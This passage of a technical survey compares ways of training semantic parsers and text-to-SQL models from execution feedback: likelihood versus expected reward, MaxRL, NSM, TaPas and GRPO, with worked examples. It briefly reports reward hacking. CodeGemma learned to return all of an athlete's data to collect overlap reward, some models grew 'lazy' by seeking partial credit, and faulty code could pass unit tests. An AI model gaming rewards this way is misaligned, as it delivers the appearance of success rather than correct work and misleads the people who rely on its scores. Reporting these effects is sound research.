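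In practice, researchers maximize the logarithm of the product, which has its maximum at the same place and turns the multiplication into a sum of logarithms. Training follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. The two gradients are:

`∇(expected reward) = ∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + … + ∇pₙ`

`∇(log-likelihood) = (1/p₁)∇p₁ + (1/p₂)∇p₂ + … + (1/pₙ)∇pₙ`

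The second line follows from the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. For an easy question with a success rate of 0.5 and a hard one with 0.01, expected reward gives both a weight of 1, while log-likelihood gives the easy one a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the hard one a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Raising either success rate by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the expected reward. It adds about 0.02 to the log-likelihood for the easy question (from 0.50 to 0.51) and about 0.69 for the hard one (from 0.01 to 0.02).

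Guu and colleagues write the same comparison in terms of individual programs. Both gradients have the form

`Σ_x Σ_z q(z) · R(z) · ∇log p_w(z | x)`

The last factor is the direction that makes program z more likely, which is also the direction a supervised learner would follow if an expert had supplied z. The factor R(z) removes the wrong programs. The two objectives differ in q(z), which sets how much weight each correct program gets in training. For expected reward, q(z) is the program's current probability, `p_w(z | x)`. For likelihood, it is that probability divided by the success rate, `p_w(z | x) / p`. The correct programs for one question therefore have a combined weight of 1 under likelihood, however unlikely they are. Under expected reward, their combined weight is 0.5 on the easy question and 0.01 on the hard one, the same fifty-fold difference as before.

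The derivation also affects how to interpret the results of Branavan and colleagues, whose fully supervised baseline was trained with a reward of 1 for the annotated sequence of actions and 0 for all others. They described this as equivalent to maximum likelihood, which is true for a single article. Over a collection of articles, however, that reward leads to a sum of probabilities, so the baseline may have neglected difficult articles. An ordinary supervised learner might have beaten the reinforcement learner by more than 11 points.

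Running every program is infeasible, and the formulas don't specify which ones to run. Policy gradient methods sample programs from the policy, so likely programs appear more often and q(z) doesn't have to be calculated separately. Likelihood methods usually take the programs from beam search and calculate q(z) explicitly. If one program has nearly all the probability, sampling will return it repeatedly, while a beam of 100 still contains 99 others. But a beam always holds the candidates that the current weights favour, so it can miss the same correct program every time.

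Weighting can matter a lot in practice. When Guu and colleagues held the search fixed and changed only q(z), accuracy after three instructions rose from under 1% with expected-reward weights to between 51% and 65% with likelihood weights. That contrast overstates the weakness of reinforcement learning, because their tuned policy gradient system did about as well as likelihood training with ordinary beam search. However, that system made no progress until they added random choices to its sampling, which also evened out the weights.

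Expected reward is the average accuracy of sampled programs, so it directly measures what most users want. It is also less sensitive to mistakes in the data. If a stored answer is wrong and no sensible program returns it, the question can lower expected reward by at most 1, whereas its log-likelihood can fall without limit as the success rate approaches zero. Likelihood has an advantage when the learner starts out poor, because success rates are then low on most questions and expected reward produces only small updates toward the programs the learner most needs to learn.

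### Dividing by successes

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tajwar and colleagues extend this comparison to training language models. They argue that likelihood is the natural objective when an output is either right or wrong, and that researchers use reinforcement learning because they can't compute gradients through sampling and checking an output. Their method, MaxRL, approximates the likelihood objective using the samples that reinforcement learning already draws.

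It starts from a standard expansion of the logarithm:

`log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …`

Since 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, (1 − p)² is the chance that two attempts both fail, and so on. The first term in the expansion of log p equals p − 1, which is the expected reward minus a constant. Maximizing expected reward therefore means maximizing the log-likelihood without its later terms. For the easy question (p = 0.5), the first term is −0.5 and the full logarithm is −0.69, so the approximation is fair. For the hard question (p = 0.01), the first term is −0.99 and the logarithm is −4.6, so the omitted terms make up most of the log-likelihood when the system rarely gets a question right.

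Estimating each term separately would be laborious, but Tajwar and colleagues found a shortcut. Suppose the model makes N attempts at a question and K of them succeed. Let Sᵢ be the direction that makes attempt i more likely, and let Rᵢ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The two estimates of the gradient are:

`expected reward: (R₁S₁ + … + R_N S_N) / N`

`MaxRL: (R₁S₁ + … + R_N S_N) / K`

The only change is to divide by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With 100 attempts each, the model might succeed 50 times on an easy question and once on a hard one. Dividing by 100 gives the hard question a fiftieth of the easy one's influence. Dividing by successes instead makes each question's update the average direction of its successes, so the two questions count equally. If a question has no successes, neither formula produces an update for it.

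Tajwar and colleagues prove that, on average, the MaxRL estimate equals the gradient of the first N terms of the expansion. Extra attempts thus have a different effect under the two methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning they reduce the noise in the estimate of a fixed objective, and in MaxRL they also bring the objective itself closer to likelihood. Their formulas give the following weights for the two questions:

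| Objective | Weight at success rate 0.5 | Weight at success rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, a method widely used for language models | 2 | about 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 2 | about 15 |
| MaxRL, 128 attempts | 2 | about 72 |
| Log-likelihood | 2 | 100 |

With 16 attempts, the hard question gets far less than its full weight of 100 because the model usually fails all 16 and learns nothing from them.

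The cleanest test used image classification, where likelihood can be computed exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on the ImageNet photo collection with either the usual likelihood objective or only a reward for naming the right class. Given enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely followed exact likelihood training, while plain policy gradient hardly improved from its low starting point. Another experiment used a million small mazes to compare MaxRL with RLOO, a standard method for maximizing expected reward. MaxRL did better with four attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128.

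The differences were smaller when training language models. A small model trained for many passes over the same grade-school mathematics problems improved more slowly with MaxRL than with the other methods at first, but did better with MaxRL after about 30 passes. Tajwar and colleagues also trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. On single attempts, MaxRL was similar to GRPO or better. Its main advantage appeared when the models could make many attempts at each problem. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model trained with MaxRL was more likely to get at least one attempt right than both the GRPO model and the model before training. With a perfect check to pick out the correct attempt, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to do equally well.

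These gains depend on how reliably the check identifies correct programs. If the only success in 100 attempts is a wrong program that returned the right answer by luck, dividing by the number of successes gives that program the question's full weight.

MaxRL needs a verdict of right or wrong, but some responses are better measured on a scale, such as how fast a piece of code runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to such rewards by treating each one as a series of pass marks. A reward of 0.7 passes every mark below 0.7, and training maximizes the log-probability of passing a mark, averaged over randomly chosen marks. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is identical to MaxRL. In experiments on speeding up code, models trained to maximize expected reward ended up copying the original code, while the best of 1,024 attempts with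 the new method was 7.7 times faster.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, questions whether likelihood is the right target. Zheng gives each question a weight of 1/p^γ, where γ is a number the researcher chooses. Setting γ to 0 gives expected reward, and 1 gives likelihood. At 0.5, the easy and hard questions would get weights of about 1.4 and 10. A larger γ puts more weight on rare successes but makes training noisier, because an update may depend heavily on one lucky attempt. Zheng concludes that the best value depends on the noise, how the researcher measures success and how readily performance on each question improves. The argument is mathematical, and part of it assumes that learning one question has no effect on another. This assumption fits semantic parsing poorly, because a parser that learns "borders" from one question can use it in many others.

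### Where the real differences lie

Much of the apparent difference between response-driven learning and reinforcement learning is vocabulary. In reinforcement learning terms, a parser that assigns probabilities to programs is a policy, right-or-wrong feedback is a reward, and an unfinished program is a state. The supervised learner inside the 2010 loop doesn't sharply separate the two fields either, because a policy gradient step on a successful program moves the weights in the same direction as a supervised step on that program.

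How the learner chooses which programs to run is a substantive difference, because it determines whether the learner ever finds a correct one. The 2010 parser, the beam search of Liang, Jordan and Klein, and a sampling policy can start with the same weights and find different programs. The choice of method also depends on the resources needed to check each program.

Methods also differ in how they weight questions, but this difference does not separate response-driven learning from reinforcement learning. AGGRESSIVE treats all its stored successes alike, whether the parser found them easy or hard. This makes it closer to likelihood than to expected reward, although it uses margins instead of probabilities. MaxRL weights questions in much the same way, and it is designed as a reinforcement learning method.

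Roth's claim therefore holds for the algorithms of 2010 but not for response-driven learning in general. The term describes where the supervision comes from, and reinforcement learning is one way to learn from that supervision. Roth comes close to this view in the same paper by describing the supervision protocol as independent of the learning model.

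## How it differs from training end to end on answers

All the learners described so far write a program, run it and learn from the response. In end-to-end training, a system learns from the same question-answer pairs without writing a program. One neural network takes in the question and the data and outputs the answer, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

This works because every step in the network is differentiable, so a tiny change in a weight produces a tiny, calculable change in the output. Backpropagation starts from the error in the answer and works back through the steps, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error.

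Gradients can't pass through a database engine. A slight change to a parser's weights usually leaves its top program and the response the same, until a change large enough to put another program on top makes the response jump, perhaps from New Mexico to Louisiana. Policy gradient and marginal likelihood methods get around this by adjusting the probabilities of whole programs, which do have a gradient with respect to the weights.

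### Answering a table question with a program

Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *TAPAS*, use a small table of wrestling champions as their example:

| Wrestler | Rank | Days as champion | Reigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou Thesz | 1 | 3,749 | 3 |
| Ric Flair | 2 | 3,103 | 8 |
| Harley Race | 3 | 1,799 | 7 |
| Dory Funk Jr. | 4 | 1,563 | 1 |
| Dan Severn | 5 | 1,559 | 2 |
| Gene Kiniski | 6 | 1,131 | 1 |

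One of their questions is "Average time as champion for top 2 wrestlers?", and the answer is 3,426 days.

Chen Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Symbolic Machines*, trained a neural network to write programs that query Freebase. (Percy Liang, who wrote the 2016 survey and co-wrote the 2011 parser, is a different researcher.) Their Neural Symbolic Machine, or NSM, has only four functions, which follow a property, filter a list, or find the largest or smallest item. More are easy to add, so suppose it also has `Top` and `Average`. It could then answer the wrestling question in three expressions:

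`(Top rows rank 2)` gives v1 = Lou Thesz, Ric Flair

`(Hop v1 days)` gives v2 = 3749, 3103

`(Average v2)` gives v3 = 3426

The network outputs one symbol at a time. Whenever it closes a bracket, an interpreter runs the expression and stores the result under a new name, such as v1. The network's memory pairs that name with a key, a list of numbers recording the network's state at that moment. The network uses these keys to choose which variable to use next. It never receives the stored values, so its work is the same however many items a variable holds.

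The interpreter also prunes the search. After `(Hop v1`, it offers only properties that the items in v1 have. On Freebase, this reduces the average number of choices from 23,000 to fewer than 100. The 2010 parser's type rules could exclude the length of Texas before running anything, whereas NSM runs the part of the program written so far and uses the results.

Even so, policy gradient training alone reached an F1 score of only 47.8 on validation questions, because so few programs earned any reward at first that the network had little to learn from. (F1 combines precision and recall, so a partly correct list gets partial credit.) Chen Liang's group therefore added a beam search that kept 100 candidate programs for each question. The system saved the candidate with the highest reward, preferring shorter programs, then trained the network on the saved programs and searched again. This bootstrapping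 resembles AGGRESSIVE with a much wider search, and it raised the score to 60.1.

The last stage restarted the network from random weights, because continuing from the bootstrapped ones seemed to leave it stuck. Policy gradient training then added each saved program to the candidates and gave it at least a tenth of the total probability. The score rose to 67.2. Starting the search with short programs that used only `Hop` raised the average F1 of the best programs found from 78.5 to 89.5.

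### Answering the same question without a query

TaPas, the system of Herzig and colleagues, starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on text. Its input is the question followed by the whole table, with markers for each word's row and column. It outputs a probability for each cell and for each of four operations: count, sum, average, and none. It answers the question by applying the most likely operation to the cells with probabilities above 0.5.

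When the answer is a name in the table, such as Ric Flair, training simply raises the probability of that cell. But 3,426 appears nowhere in the table, and the training data don't say which cells or operation produced it. TaPas handles this by making the arithmetic soft, so that each cell counts in proportion to its probability:

`count = Σ p(cell)`

`sum = Σ p(cell) × value(cell)`

`average = sum / count`

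`prediction = Σ p(operation) × result(operation)`

Suppose that, in the days column, the model gives Thesz a probability of 0.9, Flair 0.6 and Race 0.1. The soft count is 1.6, the soft sum about 5,416 and the soft average about 3,385. If the model also gives the operations average, sum and count probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the prediction is about 3,859, which is 433 too high. Backpropagation can calculate how each probability affected that error. NSM's reward would be zero for any wrong number, however close.

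Training on the soft error can still change the wrong probabilities. Here, it would correctly move probability from sum to average, but it would also raise the probability of count and lower those of both correct cells, because each of these changes lowers the prediction. In use, the model would already answer this question correctly, since it would select Thesz and Flair and take their average. Herzig and colleagues reduce this mismatch between training and use by pushing cell probabilities closer to 0 or 1, and they skip questions with extremely large errors.

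Herzig and colleagues chose this method to avoid searching for programs that return the right number. Many selections of cells can still give the right answer. For example, the answer to the question of how many champions had only one reign is 2, and counting any of the 15 pairs of cells in a six-cell column gives 2. Soft training does not remove this ambiguity, but TaPas seems to have learned to select the right cells anyway. Herzig and colleagues checked a sample of predictions by hand and found that when TaPas got an answer right by counting, adding or averaging, it had also selected the right cells 96% of the time.

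### Results on shared benchmarks

The original NSM and TaPas papers test on different data, but Herzig and colleagues compare TaPas with a 2018 successor to NSM, by several of the NSM researchers, on two sets of table questions. WikiSQL contains about 80,000 fairly simple questions that crowd workers rephrased from templates, and WikiTableQuestions is harder. The results are old, but they show how the approaches compared at the time.

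| System | WikiSQL | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 successor to NSM | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Best earlier system trained on answers | 83.9% | 44.5% |
| TaPas | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| TaPas, trained on WikiSQL first | not applicable | 48.7% |
| TaPas, given the correct cells and operation in training | 86.4% | not reported |

Trained on the same questions, TaPas roughly matched the best earlier systems. When trained first on WikiSQL, it outperformed them on WikiTableQuestions. This transfer was easy because TaPas has no query language that must fit both datasets.

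The results don't show that avoiding search was what helped TaPas, because it was also pretrained on 6.2 million tables from Wikipedia. In a shortened experiment, leaving out this pretraining reduced its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 29.0% to 17.9%, a far larger difference than any between TaPas and the older systems on that benchmark.

### What each approach gives up

TaPas needs no formal language, no interpreter and no search, but it can express very little. It cannot count the actors with an average rating above 4, because that requires averaging each actor's ratings and then counting the actors. It also has to fit the question and table into 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 10% of the errors in the sample came from tables that were too big. NSM worked with a version of Freebase that had 82 million nodes, because only the interpreter had to handle the data.

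A program can also be reused. If Ric Flair's total changes, running the three expressions again gives the new average, while TaPas has to process the table again and might select different cells. Someone who knows the query language can also read the program and see that it treats "top 2" as the first two ranks rather than the two wrestlers with the most reigns. TaPas can be partly inspected too, because it shows its chosen cells and operation, unlike an end-to-end network that outputs only the number 3,426.

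### Language models that read, reason or write code

Language models make the distinction less clear, because the same model can answer directly from a table, reason in written steps first, or write SQL or Python for a computer to run. Written reasoning isn't end-to-end in the structural sense either. Choosing a word is as discrete as choosing a program symbol, so backpropagation cannot carry an error in the answer back through the text the model sampled. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons about tables in text, rewarding it for the right answer. This is close to response-driven learning without the executor, and the paper acknowledges that the lack of code execution can lead to calculation errors.

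Whether code is better depends heavily on the table. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) tested systems on database tables, then turned some of the columns into sentences without changing the facts. *Table-r1* (Jin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of answering on tables with simple headers and with headers nested in several levels. *SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 371 expert-written questions about tables from scientific papers, with the tables left in raw LaTeX typesetting code.

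| Tables | Model | Answering in text | Running SQL or Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean database tables | GPT-4o | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| The same facts, partly as sentences | GPT-4o | 41.9% | 24.1% |
| Simple headers (WikiTableQuestions) | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 74.3% |
| Nested headers (HiTab) | GPT-4o | 82.4% | 76.4% |
| Raw LaTeX from papers | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 36.1% |

Code works best when a program can refer to each column by name and each column holds one kind of value. When the program would have to extract facts from sentences or interpret a complicated layout, reading the table works better. The rows come from different experiments, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

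A more recent comparison, using a newer model than GPT-4o, also favours queries on a well-organized table. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3.8-27B and a table of 159 records of cancer trials. The questions were about facts that the table only implies, such as the class of a drug, so the system had to select the right trials and then derive the fact for each. When the model was given the whole table, it found exactly the right set of trials for 46.1% of questions. The paper's system, which selects trials with a query, did so for 84.3% and used less than a third as many tokens.

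Their system has other parts that help, but when they replaced only the query with selection by the model, the F1 score for the derived facts fell from 78.0% to 67.6%. They also point out that a reader can check a wrong drug class against the drug's name beside it, but cannot see a trial that is missing from the answer.

When a table exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the model has to use some form of program. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TableRoute*, also found that accuracy from reading the full table generally falls as tables grow, most steeply for questions that need counting or arithmetic. Using programs did not eliminate errors in understanding the question. In a sample of failures on tables too large to read, 52% came from matching the question to the wrong columns or values.

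Different methods often fail on different questions. On a set of long tables, GPT-4o-mini reached 58.1% by reasoning in text and 54.7% by first cutting the table down. Picking a method that worked for each question, whenever there was one, would have given 69.1%, although that figure includes some lucky answers. When the model chose the method itself, it reached only 60.4%.

### The cost of hiding the steps

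*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harder learning becomes when the training data contain only final answers. In its model, a fixed rule reads a string of tokens and adds the next one. The rule runs T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain or only the question and answer, and in both cases must predict the answers to new questions. The paper calls the answers-only case "end-to-end", but this case includes any method of learning from answers, with or without a program.

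The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the set of possible rules is. One measure is the VC dimension, D, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, the examples needed grow at most in proportion to D × T when the chain is hidden, and D × log T when it is visible. They also show that growth in proportion to D × T is sometimes unavoidable. With D = 10 and T = 100, there is a set of rules for which any learner trained on fewer than 500 answers will probably get at least a quarter of new questions wrong.

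*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) sharpened both results. When the chain is visible, the number of examples needed does not depend on T if D is finite. When the chain is hidden, that number can grow at essentially any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the set of rules, so longer hidden reasoning doesn't always require more data.

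Computation may be the bigger obstacle. Joshi and colleagues consider a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. If the chain is visible, every step is an ordinary labelled example, and linear programming finds suitable weights efficiently. If only the answers are visible, they prove that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do meaningfully better than random guessing. The proof assumes that certain simple circuits are hard to learn, which would be true if, for example, RSA encryption is secure.

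This result applies both to end-to-end networks and to systems that run candidate programs, because testing a candidate against a stored answer is part of the learner's computation. But it concerns the worst case, and practical systems start with advantages. NSM considers only short programs and uses the interpreter to discard most wrong choices, while a pretrained language model has already been trained on a lot of code and written-out reasoning.

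A restricted programming language also reduces the amount of data needed. If there are N possible rules, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough, even when the chain is hidden and however long it is. For programs, log N grows roughly with the length of the program, not with how long it runs, so learning a short program that loops through a million rows takes no more examples than learning one of the same length that runs once. However, the theorem doesn't give an efficient way to find the right program.

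## Execution feedback for large language models

The parser of Clarke and colleagues needed hand-set starting weights, and the Neural Symbolic Machine needed a separate beam search, before either could learn much from feedback. Large language models are pretrained on a great deal of code, so when they are later trained to query a database, many of their first attempts are correct.

Gajjar, Sikchi and colleagues measured this in *CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (2025) on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about 95 databases. Before any training on the task, the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 52.0% of the evaluation questions correctly with a single SQL query. When it wrote six queries per question, at least one was correct for 67.3% of the questions. A learner that samples six queries per question therefore has a correct query to learn from on about two-thirds of the questions in its first round. The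 2010 parser started at 22.2% on a much smaller database.

Reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for right results and no supervised stage, then raised the model's single-query accuracy to 60.0%. That is below the 67.3% it reached with six tries before this training, so the gain may come largely from more often choosing queries it could already write. The model had also learned from code in its pretraining text, much of which people wrote, though not for these questions.

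### From Seq2SQL to reasoning models

Execution rewards for SQL predate large language models. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a neural network to write queries for the WikiSQL tables, with a reward of +1 for the right result, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for an invalid query. The reward was used to train only the WHERE clause, which sets the conditions for choosing rows. The order of these conditions doesn't affect the result, so a query for males over 18 returns the same rows whichever condition comes first. Ordinary supervised training penalizes the order that the annotator didn't use, while the execution reward is the same for both.

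Zhong and colleagues still relied heavily on gold queries, the correct queries that come with a dataset. They trained every part of the network on these queries and later switched only the part that writes the WHERE clause to training on rewards. Test accuracy was 59.4% with the switch and 57.1% without it. *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision* (2018) trained its SQL generator without gold queries, using reinforcement learning on questions and answers.

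*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied rewards of this kind to a large general-purpose model. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any worked examples. Its instructions were to reason before answering. In mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a stored one. For competition programming problems, a compiler could run the model's code on test cases. A separate reward, with equal weight, covered only the format.

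The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, so the model produced more than 5 million outputs.

The mathematics training is like that of Reasoning-Table, since the model reasons in text and no program runs. The programming part is response-driven learning in the full sense, because unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function has to work on many inputs, so checking it takes several tests, as it did for the solitaire rules of Goldwasser and Roth. The model can write the code in any way that passes the tests, although faulty code can pass too.

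### How GRPO works

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). For each question, the model samples a group of outputs and the check gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each output did than the rest of its group:

`Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards`

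Here rᵢ is the reward for output i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose a model writes four SQL queries to answer the question about the average time as champion for the top two wrestlers. Each query earns a reward of 1 if it returns the right result, 0.1 if it runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 if it fails to run.

| Query | Response | Reward | Advantage |
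|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT AVG(days) FROM champions WHERE rank <= 2` | 3,426 | 1 | +1.72 |
| `SELECT SUM(days) FROM champions WHERE rank <= 2` | 6,852 | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| `SELECT AVG(days) FROM champions` | 2,151 | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| `SELECT AVG(time) FROM champions` | Error: no such column | 0 | −0.74 |

The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantage for the correct query is (1 − 0.3) / 0.41, or about 1.72.

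The update makes every token in the correct query more likely and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The first query raises the probability of `WHERE rank <= 2` more than the second lowers it. `SUM` becomes less likely because it appears only in a wrong query. Comparing several attempts thus separates some of the good choices from the bad ones, even though each query receives only one reward.

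GRPO has two safeguards that keep the model from changing too fast. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the sample. Once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further does not improve the training objective. GRPO also adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before this training.

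GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

In GRPO, if all the outputs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that fails on all eight attempts while an easier one gets more attempts than it needs. Even with 16 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate fails all of them about 85% of the time. GRPO therefore benefits greatly from a model that already writes plausible programs, because a poor one would waste most of its groups.

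Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight GRPO gives each question. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gave the hard question in the earlier comparison with likelihood a weight of about 10, but an easy question with p = 0.99 gets the same weight. GRPO therefore amplifies rare failures on easy questions as much as rare successes on hard ones, whereas likelihood amplifies only the rare successes.

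Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO is equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to RLOO, the expected-reward method from the maze experiment.

### Training on answers without SQL

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, used GRPO in a setup close to that of Clarke and colleagues, whom they cite as a precedent. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, on 2,961 questions about athletes and their medals. The models saw the questions and a description of the database, but no SQL queries for those questions. As in Clarke and colleagues' 2010 work, the stored answers came from running queries that the learner never saw. Here, those queries came from templates.

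The reward was −100 for a query that failed to run and 1 for one that ran. A query that ran could earn up to 100 more for overlap with the right answer, and an exact match earned another 1,000, for a total of 1,101. An exact match would therefore probably have a far larger effect than a partly correct answer.

However, GRPO received only two candidates per question, taken from a beam search. If their rewards are a and b, with a the larger, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is (a − b)/2. The advantages are therefore always +1 and −1:

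| The two candidates | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, failed query | 1,101 and −100 | +1 and −1 |
| Exact match, half-right list | 1,101 and 51 | +1 and −1 |
| Half-right list, nothing right | 51 and 1 | +1 and −1 |
| Two failed queries | −100 and −100 | 0 and 0 |

(Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which turns every 1 into 0.71.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also makes the general point that, with two samples, this division keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The reward sizes that Kulkarni and Srikumar chose still determined which candidate ranked higher, but a bonus of 10 would have produced the same updates as the bonus of 1,000.

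| Measure | SQLCoder before | SQLCoder after | CodeGemma before | CodeGemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, main test | 31.49% | 49.83% | 49.48% | 49.65% |
| Exact match, hard questions | 13.27% | 27.53% | 32.34% | 33.17% |
| Exact match, altered data | 29.18% | 47.07% | 42.63% | 42.20% |
| Queries that failed to run, main test | 25.43% | 14.71% | 11.07% | 4.50% |

On the main test of 578 questions, SQLCoder answered 106 more correctly after training. The number of queries that failed to run fell by only 62, so cleaner syntax cannot explain the whole gain. For example, one question was about an athlete's "International" medals. The untrained model's query searched for a tournament with that name, while the trained model's query counted medals from all tournaments and returned the right answer. The gain was similar when Kulkarni and Srikumar tested the model on tables with altered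 years and medals, where remembered facts do not help.

CodeGemma answered one more question correctly after training. Far fewer of its queries failed to run, but most of those it repaired must still have returned wrong answers. Normalization may be part of the reason, because it gives a query that merely runs the same advantage over a failed query as a perfect one gets. CodeGemma also learned to return everything about an athlete to earn the reward for overlap.

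SQLCoder's final accuracy was almost the same as CodeGemma's starting accuracy, so part of its large gain may have come from learning skills that CodeGemma already had. It came close to the 52.08% of SQLCoder-70B, a model ten times its size, but was well behind GPT-4o's 65.22%. Kulkarni and Srikumar did not fine-tune any model on the gold queries for the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost by training without them.

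### Gold queries inside the check

The leading text-to-SQL systems also learn from execution, but most of them need a gold query for every training question. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the data company Snowflake. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if its query returns the same result as the gold query on the same database, 0.1 if its query runs but returns something else, and 0 otherwise.

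*SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with more parts. The model gets 1 point for the right format, 2 for a query that runs and 3 for the right result, and loses the same amounts for failures. A correct query also earns a bonus that depends on the lengths of the reasoning and the SQL.

Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a constant, does not affect GRPO, so some of the differences between the three reward schemes don't matter. Rescaling each scheme to run from 0 to 1 shows the differences that do. The SQL-R1 row is for correctly formatted outputs and excludes the length bonus.

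| System | Fails to run | Runs, wrong result | Right result | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Srikumar | −100 | 1 to 101 | 1,101 | 0, 0.08 to 0.17, 1 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0, 0.1, 1 |
| SQL-R1 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0.14, 1 |

These rewards are almost the same. This fits what Yao and colleagues report, that none of the other reward designs they tried significantly improved results. More detailed rewards even made their models "lazy", producing queries that earned quick partial credit instead of correct ones.

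Reasoning-SQL, a system described in the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), rewards a model partly for writing queries that share word sequences with the gold query. This is no longer response-driven learning, because the reward depends on the text of the gold query as well as on what it returns.

With the simpler rewards, the gold query is used to check the model's output instead of as a training target, but a person or program still has to write it. The training data for Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 included 8,017 questions with gold queries from BIRD and 7,957 from Spider, another benchmark. Stored answers would be enough in principle, but queries are probably used in part because these datasets already include them. A result can also contain many rows, which would be tedious to compile by hand.

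Gold queries also helped prepare some of the models before reinforcement learning. The best Arctic model started from OmniSQL, which other researchers had trained on 2.5 million synthetic questions paired with SQL. The starting model matters a great deal. QwQ-32B, a model built for mathematics and general reasoning, began more than 10 points behind Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SQL. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B reached 55.2% on BIRD, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 64.9%.

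The gain from reinforcement learning also tends to shrink as the starting model improves. Ma and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 58.2% to 63.1% on BIRD, but the 14-billion-parameter version only from 66.1% to 67.1%. Ma and colleagues report a higher score for the 7B model before this training than Gajjar and colleagues do (58.2% versus 52.0%), perhaps because the former generate eight queries per question and choose among them by vote.

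When annotations are used to check a model's output, mistakes in the annotations make the check less reliable. Yao and colleagues found that many gold queries in BIRD and Spider returned empty results. They removed these examples, along with queries that took more than five seconds to run. Liang, Jordan and Klein had also found, with their job listings, that an empty result makes a poor target.

Many errors are harder to spot. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that SQL experts checked about 2,500 BIRD training examples for a system called ReViSQL and found errors in 61.1% of them. The gold query itself was wrong in 52.1%. With the same algorithm, training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9 points. That is more than most changes to the reward have achieved, and it suggests that the quality of the check now limits these systems at least as much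 as the learning method does.

### Finding the faulty part

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so it still has the fault assignment problem. When one wrong condition makes a long query fail, the update also penalizes the correct parts. Several methods from 2026 use clues in the response to find the faulty part.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-SQL*, give separate rewards to the clauses of a query, such as FROM, WHERE and SELECT. Take the question "Which champions had more than one reign?" and this query:

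`SELECT wrestler FROM champions WHERE reigns > 2`

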